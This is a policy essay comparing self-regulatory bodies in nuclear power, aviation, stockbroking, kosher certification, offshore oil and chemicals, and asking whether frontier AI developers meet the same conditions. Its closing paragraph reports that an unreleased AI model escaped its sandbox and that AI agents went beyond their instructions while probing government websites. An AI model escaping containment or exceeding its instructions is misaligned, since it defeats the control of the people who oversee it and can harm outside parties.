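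## Aviation, stockbroking and kosher food: success under different conditions

INPO had so many advantages that we can't tell from its record alone which ones it needed. Other industries have regulated themselves without some of them. US airlines cut their accident rate without inspecting one another, stockbrokers answer to a body with more than 3,000 member firms, and rival rabbis certify kosher food with little help from the government. If one of these systems worked without an advantage INPO had, that advantage isn't strictly necessary, though it may still have helped INPO.

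### How airlines report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The lesson of Davis-Besse went unshared in the same way before Three Mile Island. Partly in response to the crash, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes the names before passing on the lessons.

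In the late 1990s the FAA and the airlines added programs of their own. The best known is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which pilots, mechanics and others can report an honest mistake without being punished. The protection doesn't cover deliberate recklessness. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017. The pilots reported it themselves and explained that they had seen only taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Pilots who feared losing their licenses might have said much less.

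This kind of trust is easy to lose. American and Delta once left ASAP over worries that pilots who came forward would be punished anyway, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. Government auditors, by contrast, worried that some employees mistook the program for an amnesty. In a 2009 report quoted by the aviation news service AIN (2009), they called ASAP as it then stood "a missed opportunity".

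A single airline may see a problem too rarely to recognize it, just as no single nuclear plant could have spotted the rise in generator failures. So in 2007 the FAA and the industry began pooling their data in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, or ASIAS. By 2018 it covered 99 percent of US airline operations.

### How the industry chooses what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. An FAA analyst who took part in the response later described a crisis of public confidence in flying (AeroSafety World, 2007). In February 1997 a White House commission set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that target.

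CAST is not pure self-regulation, because it has one chair from industry and one from government. But it is voluntary. Members send officials senior enough to commit their organizations, and CAST expects every member to support a fix once the group has agreed on it. Its method has four steps:

1. A team of analysts takes well-documented accidents of one type and writes out the chain of events in each. The first team studied ten crashes in which pilots flew into the ground without losing control.
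2. The team lists everything that might have broken the chain and scores each idea for how well it would have worked.
3. Another team removes the weakest ideas and those that are impractical, for instance because they cost too much or would need years of rulemaking.
4. CAST picks from the rest, using estimates of how much risk each project would remove and what it would cost.

The first two rounds produced 298 ideas, which CAST reduced to 13 projects.

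To compare projects, CAST's analysts give every past accident a severity score. In a made-up example, the record contains one crash scored 10 and another scored 5. A new cockpit warning would have had a 60 percent chance of preventing the worse crash and a 20 percent chance of preventing the other, so it would remove 6 + 1 = 7 of the 15 points, or about 47 percent of the risk.

The expected savings gave airlines a commercial reason to cooperate. CAST estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and cut the average cost of accidents from $90 to $32 per flight, saving more than $670 million a year. Even if the savings estimate was several times too high, the plan would have paid for itself.

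### What the airlines achieved

By late 2007, CAST's analysts estimated that its projects had removed 73 percent of the risk, slightly short of the target. This figure comes from the scoring method, so it reflects what the analysts thought their fixes would have prevented in the past, not a count of crashes. The FAA says fatality risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and new regulations as well as CAST.

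The commission set its target after an unusually bad 30 months, so any comparison that starts in the mid-1990s will look good. The accident rate would probably have fallen somewhat even if nobody had done anything. But luck is a poor explanation for the period from February 2009 to January 2025, when US passenger airlines had no accident that killed more than one person.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes consortia as key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power. As with INPO, nobody has separated CAST's contribution from the regulator's. The evidence is better for some of CAST's individual fixes. Pooled reports showed that a terrain warning system was going off when aircraft were in no danger, and that pilots were starting to distrust it. Analysts worked out what was triggering the alarms, CAST adopted two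 changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

### The 737 MAX and the Potomac collision

The FAA published its account of this success in August 2018. Less than three months later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, new flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

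Neither airline was American, so the US figures don't include the crashes, but the FAA had approved the aircraft. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the approval work, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Boeing's membership in CAST did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. CAST learns mainly from aircraft already in service, so it had little chance of catching a flaw in a new design when the manufacturer was misleading even the regulator. The 737 MAX is a strong argument against letting a company approve its own products, but a weaker one against pooling reports.

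The collision over the Potomac River on 29 January 2025 is more direct evidence against pooled reporting. An Army helicopter hit a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and its chair told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that pilots had filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024.

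Airplanes and helicopters had also come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. A helicopter flying at the maximum recommended height over the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane landing on the runway the jet was using. The FAA was supposed to review such routes every year but could produce no record of doing so. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

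Collecting reports isn't enough if nobody has to act on them. INPO's inspectors go back to check whether a plant has carried out their recommendations, and FAA inspectors can increase their surveillance of an airline that ignores a risk CAST has identified. But in this case the FAA itself had to act, because it designs the helicopter routes and runs the control tower as well as regulating the airlines. No agency had similar powers over the FAA. In July 2026, 18 months after the collision, NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy was still pressing for action on the board's proposals (Homendy 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

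The Washington Times (2013) reported that confidentiality agreements also partly limited what the FAA could do with the data, though an FAA official said that airlines would not hand over the information without such agreements. INPO defends its own secrecy in the same way.

The collision pushed US airline deaths past the FAA's goal for the year, though it doesn't cancel out 16 good years. The goal for the year to September 2025, given in *Aviation Safety*, was fewer than 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board. US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so the goal allowed about 44 deaths, and the collision killed 64 people on the jet alone. The longer trend is still good. Airlines worldwide now average one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade ago, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

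The airlines shared most of INPO's conditions. Passengers who are afraid of flying may avoid every airline, the FAA can ground a carrier, and only 46 airlines were in the data pool in 2018. The main condition they lacked was peer inspection. Unlike the utilities that founded INPO, airlines compete hard for passengers, but they compete on fares and routes and seldom on safety, so telling a rival about a faulty warning system does them little competitive harm.

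### FINRA: membership by law

FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US stockbrokers, has more than 3,000 member firms. That is too many for their chief executives to meet privately and hear one another's grades, as the chief executives of INPO's members do. The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, so few can stay out.

Several recent proposals would copy the FINRA model for AI. One of them, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), explains how the government keeps control of FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The industry pays for FINRA, but public governors outnumber industry governors on its board by 12 to 10. FINRA's own staff inspect the firms, although people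 from the industry usually sit on the panels that hear contested cases.

FINRA punishes its members far more often than INPO does. These figures come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*:

| Year | Disciplinary actions | Fines and surrendered profits | Money returned to customers | Firms expelled | People barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | $60.7 million | $25.2 million | 2 | 246 |
| 2021 | 782 | $97.9 million | $47.0 million | 1 | 269 |
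| 2022 | 743 | $64.4 million | $26.2 million | 7 | 227 |
| 2023 | 610 | $103.2 million | $7.5 million | 5 | 178 |
| 2024 | 730 | $75.6 million | $24.0 million | 4 | 182 |

In five years FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people from the industry, while INPO appears never to have suspended anyone. This is partly because FINRA can expel a small brokerage with little effect on the public, whereas a utility that lost its INPO membership would still have a reactor to run.

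The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 percent from its count for 2024. Total sanctions nevertheless rose 77 percent, to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Fines also rose, but Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* notes that they would have fallen 15 percent without a $26 million penalty against the trading company Robinhood.

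Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is policing them less. An analysis quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) gives the second explanation, describing "a significant reining-in" of enforcement. Executives at small firms complain that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back.

### What counts against FINRA

The worst scandal for stockbrokers' self-regulation predates FINRA. In the early 1990s, its predecessor, the NASD, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, and dealers earned the gap between their buying and selling prices. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many of the most popular stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more. With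 a 25-cent gap, an investor who bought and resold 1,000 shares would lose $125 more than with a 12.5-cent gap. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it.

Later, Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from inside a member firm. FINRA pointed out that it had no authority over the firm's investment advice business. But in 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued, and that FINRA had also mishandled warnings about Allen Stanford's fraud. The SEC, the powerful regulator behind FINRA, missed Madoff's fraud too, despite receiving detailed complaints about him for years.

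In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7 percent of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred many of these people but often didn't.

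The study is possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so the public knows more about misconduct by stockbrokers than about poor management at nuclear plants. But the records omit undetected fraud, and disciplinary totals measure FINRA's enforcement activity rather than brokers' honesty.

Shared fate is also weak in stockbroking. A scandal can make investors wary of every broker, but it can also send a disgraced firm's customers to its rivals. Even without shared fate, the law can keep thousands of firms in a self-regulatory body, but FINRA's record suggests that the law can't make them care much about each other's conduct.

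### Kosher food: rivals who check each other

In 1925, New York City officials estimated that 40 percent of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Trade and consumer groups thought the share was higher. Shoppers couldn't tell because kosher meat looks like any other meat. By the late 1930s, the city and state had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes how private certifiers eventually curbed the fraud after the government had been unable to.

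Packaged food made this easier. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and supervision all the way to the shop, so a butcher could save a lot by cheating. A cake-mix factory needs an initial inspection and then further visits, sometimes only once a year, and it can spread the cost over thousands of boxes. The Orthodox Union, now the largest certifier, persuaded food companies that its symbol would get them better shelf space. A manager at Duncan Hines recalled that cake-mix sales rose 40 percent in the two months after certification. Other things probably contributed, but companies that believed such stories had a good reason to pay for certification.

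The self-regulation in kosher food is among the certifiers, who have no government agency setting their standards. They inspect the food companies from outside, so the companies are not regulating themselves. The certifiers appear to have a conflict of interest, because the companies they judge pay their fees. The same arrangement failed elsewhere. Lytton mentions a private auditor that rated a peanut company's safety "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

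The Orthodox Union pays its inspectors a fixed salary whether or not a product passes. This protects the inspectors' judgment, but the organization still wants the fees. Lytton gives several reasons why kosher certifiers are reliable anyway, including that some shoppers watch them closely. About 12 million Americans buy kosher food because it is kosher, and 8 percent of them, nearly a million people, are religious Jews with a strong reason to check. They read ingredient lists, call the certifiers' hotlines and warn one another about mistakes, whereas few people who bought peanut butter knew who had audited the factory.

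Certifiers also have to check each other. Ice cream is kosher only if the vanilla extract in it is kosher, so whoever certifies the ice cream relies on whoever certified the vanilla. If the vanilla turns out not to be kosher, both certifiers look bad. Most certifiers rely on each other in this way, so nearly all of them have a reason to watch the others. There are more than 300 certifiers, but five control more than 80 percent of the market, which makes it easier to agree on standards.

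Finally, the rabbis who run the agencies go to the same trade meetings, pray together, and often lead congregations whose members buy the food. A rabbi whose agency gains a client by lowering its standards will have to face the others for years. Many of the rabbis also consider it a serious sin to cause another Jew to eat nonkosher food, a motive that few other industries can copy.

A scandal in Los Angeles in 2013 tested these relationships. The owner of the city's largest kosher meat seller smuggled in repackaged meat while the supervisor was away on personal business. Lytton recounts in *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food Certification* that several restaurants dropped the certifier responsible and moved to a rival. To win back trust, the certifier asked the Orthodox Union to audit its supervision at three restaurants, which the Orthodox Union reportedly did for free. This was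 real peer inspection, but it came only after the fraud was public.

### How reliable is the kosher label?

Lytton offers two pieces of evidence but calls neither conclusive. The Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year, investigates about 500 possible misuses of its symbol, and takes action in about 50, or one for every 10,000 products. But these are only the cases that came to its attention, and the figures are its own.

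The other evidence is independent and comes from New York State inspectors, who made more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 kosher food factories between 2005 and 2010. They found four violations and issued 16 warnings, or roughly one problem for every 185 visits. This compares very well with the 40 percent estimated for 1925, although that estimate was for meat, which is much easier to fake profitably than a product like cake mix. In 2011 the state dismissed ten of its eleven inspectors to save money, so little new evidence of this kind is available. In a shorter version of the argument published by the Cato Institute, Lytton notes that inspections cost a government money but earn a certifier fees. That gives certifiers a reason to inspect more and perhaps also, as some critics allege, to certify products that don't need it.

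### Which of INPO's conditions were necessary

| Condition | INPO | US airlines | Stockbrokers | Kosher certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Peer inspection | Yes | No, they pool reports instead | No, FINRA's staff inspect | Informal, through shared ingredients |
| Backstop regulator | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Few members | Yes, 22 | Fairly few, 46 in the data pool in 2018 | No, more than 3,000 | No, but five dominate |
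| Measurable outcome | Yes, through scrams and near misses | Yes, though crashes are rare | Partly, since hidden fraud goes uncounted | Partly, mostly from certifiers' own figures |

Peer inspection isn't necessary, since the airlines did well without it. They had a substitute in operating data, which nuclear plants can't fully match. American airlines make millions of flights a year in similar aircraft, and many of their problems show up in reports and flight data before anyone dies. A country with 95 reactors produces far less data, so its inspectors have to examine each one more closely.

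A small membership isn't necessary either, if the law compels firms to join or a few large firms set the standard. FINRA is the only one of these bodies to have lasted with both a large, scattered membership and weak shared fate. Its success is also the most doubtful, so it is better evidence that such a body can survive than that it can work well.

Kosher certification comes closest to showing that self-regulation can work without a strong government regulator. But customers can't replace the regulator when the harm falls on outsiders. A false kosher label harms the buyer, who can switch to another brand, while people who live near a reactor can't protect themselves from an accident by choosing another electricity company.

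In all four cases, firms face consequences if they leave or ignore the rules. A utility that quits INPO risks losing its insurance, an airline that ignores CAST's warnings can expect more FAA inspections, and a brokerage outside FINRA generally can't deal with the public. If other certifiers stop trusting a kosher agency, its clients will struggle to sell their ingredients. These consequences may be the most important thing the cases have in common, but all four bodies survived, and some that failed may have had similar consequences in place.

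## Attempts to copy INPO in other countries and industries

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world founded a body much like INPO, and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill a presidential commission urged oil companies to do the same. Chemical manufacturers had already set up their own program, Responsible Care, which had no inspectors. All three industries had good reason to fear a competitor's accident, but each industry's version lacked something INPO had.

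### WANO before Fukushima

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Its head office is in London, and it has regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Like INPO, it sends teams of working experts to review plants and shares lessons from accidents and near misses.

WANO's members have less in common than American utilities do. Some are private companies and others belong to governments, and each answers to its own national regulator. If an American chief executive ignores INPO, the NRC can close the plant. Elsewhere, WANO depends on the local regulator being as strong and independent as the NRC. In Japan before 2011, the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did both jobs.

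Peer review also took a long time to spread. WANO carried out its first in Hungary in 1992, made reviews an obligation of membership in 2006, and by 2010 had visited every station in the world at least once. In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, slides for a summer school in Oxford, WANO's managing director reported that it aimed to review each station every six years, while INPO was visiting American plants every two (Felgate, 2011). Even on the six-year schedule, 21 stations were overdue, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews.

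Sharing lessons was not working well either. WANO asked for one event report per reactor per year, but about 30 reactors, or roughly one in 15, sent none. Many plants were also not using the lessons WANO passed on. Felgate calculated that 62 percent of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had.

### What the reviewers did not look at

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. WANO's reviewers had visited the plant, as they had every other station, but they had concentrated on how well people ran plants and prevented accidents. Felgate acknowledged that WANO had paid less attention to limiting the damage once an accident began. Emergency preparedness was not yet a core part of a review, and reviewers did not routinely cover used fuel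 storage or plant design.

A plant could do well in that kind of review and still be poorly protected against a large tsunami. INPO (2012) says Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, were "in good condition" on the morning of the tsunami, with well-maintained equipment, and that nobody expected or was prepared for what happened. But the industry had received some warnings. Felgate's slides list a flood at a French plant in 1999, a tsunami at an Indian plant in 2004, and an earthquake in 2007 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which had the same owner as Fukushima Daiichi.

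This was partly a weakness of INPO's method, not only of the international copy. Peer reviewers compare a plant with the best practice they know, so if the whole industry underestimates floods, they probably will too. WANO's survey suggests the problem was widespread. Six days after the tsunami, WANO told operators to check how their plants would cope with floods, earthquakes and a complete loss of power. Operators replied for every commercial reactor except those at the two Fukushima plants. The most common gap, counted 218 times, was equipment that a plant would need after an earthquake but was not rated to survive one. WANO also counted 203 gaps in procedures, including some procedures that plants had not yet written or put into use.

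### How WANO tightened its reviews

WANO set up a commission of senior industry figures within three weeks of the accident. Prozesky, WANO's chief executive, writes in *Safety seven years on* that the commission's work led to 12 projects and that peer reviews now cover emergency response plans. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reports that reviewers also check how a station would keep its used fuel cool, and that WANO has extended its work to the safety of plant designs.

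WANO's *Peer Review* describes a 2015 visit to the Ohi plant in Japan, where managers had put a lot of time into meeting new safety rules written after Fukushima. The review team found that the changes made to meet those rules had unintentionally made the plant worse at managing safety while its reactors were shut down. WANO chose a flattering case, but outside experts are well placed to catch this sort of problem, since a regulator may be slow to notice the side effects of its own rules.

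Broader reviews help only if the plant's owner acts on them. Felgate expected WANO to hold members more accountable for meeting their obligations, but only the owner or the national regulator can close a dangerous plant.

### The proposal for an oil industry INPO

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The accident killed 11 workers and spilled nearly five million barrels of oil. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the presidential commission recommended that the industry set up a safety institute based on INPO's principles, alongside stronger government regulation.

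The commissioners thought the industry had the money to regulate itself and a motive to do so, because an accident at the worst company could hurt all the others. The government also had unusual leverage because the oil under federal waters belongs to the public, so officials could require companies to join the institute before drilling.

But they saw several reasons not to copy INPO exactly. Reactors stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move between wells with different geology. Oil companies also compete over technology, and the head of the federal offshore regulator worried that they would not want rivals to see it during inspections. Responsibility is harder to assign offshore because no company does all the work itself. BP was in charge of the Macondo well, but nine of the 11 people killed worked for Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton had prepared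 the faulty cement. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes an industry split among many specialists, often with different goals and safety practices.

The number of sites was less of an obstacle than it might seem. The country had about as many offshore exploration rigs as nuclear plant sites (66), and the commissioners suggested starting with the riskiest operations and adding others later.

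The commissioners' firmest condition was that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote many of the industry's technical standards and was also its main lobbyist. The government had turned many API standards into federal regulations. Industry representatives told the commissioners that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level almost any operator could easily achieve.

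API had also spent years opposing a rule that would have made every offshore company adopt a safety management system, although many of the same companies already used one in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones. That gap has several possible causes, but it made API's case for leaving safety to voluntary practice hard to defend. INPO avoided this conflict between lobbying and promoting safety by leaving lobbying to a separate trade association.

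### The Center for Offshore Safety

The offshore oil industry created a safety body but did not make it independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API). API's board approved the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) in March 2011, and API and its members fund it, according to SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety*. In the 2016 report *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, suggested making COS independent of API and requiring every organization working offshore to join. The industry then had about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors.

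Charlie Williams, COS's director at the time, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* that "we'd love for everybody to be a member" and that nonmembers could use COS's tools anyway. Nonmembers can use a guidance document, but they can also ignore it. COS kept its ties to API. It collects safety data from its members and publishes the results every year, according to World Oil (2022).

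COS's main task is to support the safety management systems that API had opposed and that the government made compulsory after the spill. Each operator must have written procedures covering 17 subjects, such as analyzing hazards, maintaining critical equipment and managing contractors. An accredited audit firm checks the system every three years. The operator then sends the audit and a plan for fixing any problems to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore regulator. The federal rule, 30 CFR Part 250 Subpart S, incorporates COS's audit documents, so COS's standards have legal force that INPO's lack.

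The audits are much less thorough than an INPO inspection. BSEE (2024) analyzed 50 audits from late 2020 to late 2023 and found improvement in 12 of the 17 subjects. It saw "stalled progress" in the other five, which included hazard analysis and equipment maintenance and accounted for most of the problems. Many of the promised fixes were superficial, such as correcting a document or restocking protective gear. The typical working drilling rig had not been audited for several years, if ever, which is a serious gap because the Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig.

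### Has offshore drilling become safer?

The first results showed no deaths and no losses of well control among COS's members in the Gulf in 2013, according to *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), an article published by API. A loss of well control is an uncontrolled flow of oil, gas or other fluid, like the one that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon. BSEE's *Performance Data Table 2024* (2025) shows seven losses of well control across the whole US offshore industry in 2013. COS's members may have been much safer than the rest of the industry, but COS relies on companies to report their own incidents.

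Deaths are easier to check, and Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former federal offshore official, compared COS's count with the government's. From 2020 to 2024, COS recorded three of the 12 deaths that the government classed as occupational. At least six of the nine it left out involved companies outside COS, but one worker died during an operation for a member. COS's members accounted for 78 percent of offshore activity in 2024. Nonmembers included several important operators and major drilling contractors, such as Transocean.

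The government's counts of lost well control cover both members and nonmembers. The first row in the table comes from the presidential commission and covers only the Gulf, where nearly all US offshore drilling takes place. The other rows are BSEE's national figures.

| Years | Losses of well control | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2009 | 79 | 5.6 |
| 2011–2015 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 2016–2020 | 6 | 1.2 |
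| 2021–2024 | 14 | 3.5 |

These totals make the industry look safer than it was, because companies were also doing less drilling. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) divides the events by hours of drilling and other well work. The resulting rate in 2021 was almost twice its previous peak in 2013, even though BSEE's count had fallen from seven events to four. Hours of well work must therefore have dropped by roughly 70 percent. The rate also varies widely because there are so few events a year. There were none in 2024, which is encouraging, but there were also none in 2017, before the 2021 peak.

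COS's own figures are just as erratic. Its members reported four incidents in the most serious category in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. The National Academies concluded that offshore safety management had improved since 2010, partly thanks to COS, but that the data were still too immature to show how much the risk of another disaster had changed. They also found no visible, industry-wide commitment to a safety culture, which the presidential commission had most wanted. The committee was unlikely to be biased against COS, since one member was COS's former director and still a consultant to it. The National Academies disclosed this conflict of interest.

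BSEE, the regulator behind COS, can require safety management systems only from operators, even though contractors do at least 80 percent of offshore work. Regulators in the North Sea can impose them on contractors directly.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care because the public had turned against the industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

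The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. A company had to reduce its waste, for instance, but could choose how and by how much, so it might start with office paper. Each company graded its own progress and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the codes, but it never did so in the 1990s.

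King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this approach reduced pollution. They used reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The comparison worked like this:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that a company must report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
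2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit.
3. They scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, then averaged the scores for each company, giving larger facilities more weight.
4. They compared how quickly members' and nonmembers' scores improved from one year to the next, adjusting for differences such as company size and how dirty the company was to begin with.

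The second step matters because members were mostly large companies in dirtier branches of the industry, so comparing total emissions alone would have made them look worse than they were. Even after this adjustment, members polluted more than similar companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test relies only on companies that joined or left the program during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160, so there was little data to draw on. The results show no sign that Responsible Care sped up members' progress, and they provide weaker evidence that members improved more slowly than other companies.

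Members were still getting cleaner, and the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But nonmembers began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest the program may have shifted public pressure onto companies that had not joined. Later comparisons of members' plants with similar plants were no more favorable, and several found that membership raised the toxicity-weighted intensity of air pollution by 7 to 9 percent.

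Emissions were only part of what the program covered. A company could have become better at preventing accidents like the one at Bhopal without cutting its routine pollution, but King and Lenox did not test whether this happened.

### After outside audits became compulsory

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, eventually required outside audits. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo them, according to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). This fixed the most obvious flaw in the original program, but the association's published results can't show whether it made members cleaner, because they don't compare members with other companies and the association says in *Protecting the Environment* that it does not independently verify the data.

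The figures can also change a lot from one edition to the next. In the 2024 edition, the association reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2 percent since 2017, and noted that 14 percent more facilities were reporting them. A year later, it reported a 6 percent fall since 2017. It also stopped reporting total emissions of sulfur and nitrogen oxides and began reporting their intensity, which can improve even while total pollution rises.

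### The part missing in each case

WANO has peer inspectors, and every operator is a member. But not every country has a strong regulator to back it, and before 2011 its reviews were too infrequent and too narrow. COS has a regulator that requires audits, but it is not independent of API, does not include every company, and has no teams of experts from rival companies to inspect the rigs. Responsible Care began without outside inspection or a credible penalty, and it was run by a trade association whose original purpose was to protect companies from regulation.

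King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and they think the NRC filled that role for INPO. The government could have done something similar offshore by allowing only members of an independent institute to drill. The presidential commission pointed out this option within a year of the spill, when the industry was least able to refuse.

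## Do frontier AI developers meet the same conditions?

Frontier AI developers clearly meet only one of the conditions that helped INPO, which is a small membership, and only inside the United States. An accident at one developer could hurt the others, but they compete much harder than the nuclear utilities did, seldom inspect each other and have no agreed way to count near misses.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 | Met? | Strength of the evidence |
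|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident hurt every owner | One company's incidents bring pressure on all, but customers can switch | Partly | Moderate, since no disaster has tested it |
| Small membership | A few dozen operators, all under one regulator | About five US leaders, with Chinese and open-weight developers outside | In the US only | Strong |
| Little rivalry | Separate sales territories | Same customers, secret methods | No | Strong |
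| Peer inspection | Regular visits by teams from other utilities | One published exchange of tests, plus invited evaluators | Barely | Strong |
| Measurable outcome | Scrams and other events that plants must report | No agreed count of near misses | No | Strong |
| A mild first disaster | A melted core but little harm to the public | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear power or nuclear weapons. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has many uses, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Several of INPO's conditions are useful mainly for that reason.

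### Would one developer's disaster hurt the rest?

Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation. At worst, it could cause an "AI winter", in which the industry shrinks or collapses and the public loses the benefits of AI for a generation.

This depends on whether outsiders can tell the companies apart. Trout thinks they mostly can for everyday reliability, because anyone can look up how often a chatbot makes things up or read reviews of the code it writes. A company with an unreliable chatbot will therefore mostly hurt itself, losing some customers to rivals. Business customers find it harder to foresee what a system will do once they use it throughout their operations. Hardly anyone outside the industry could judge which company is better at preventing a rare disaster.

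Polling gives the idea some support. Trout cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which only 17 percent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. People who already distrust a technology may not consider which company caused an accident. But people can worry about AI and still use it every day, and the survey had no question about what they would do after a disaster.

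OpenAI provided a small test in 2026, when it paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in late September, just after disclosing several incidents from the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

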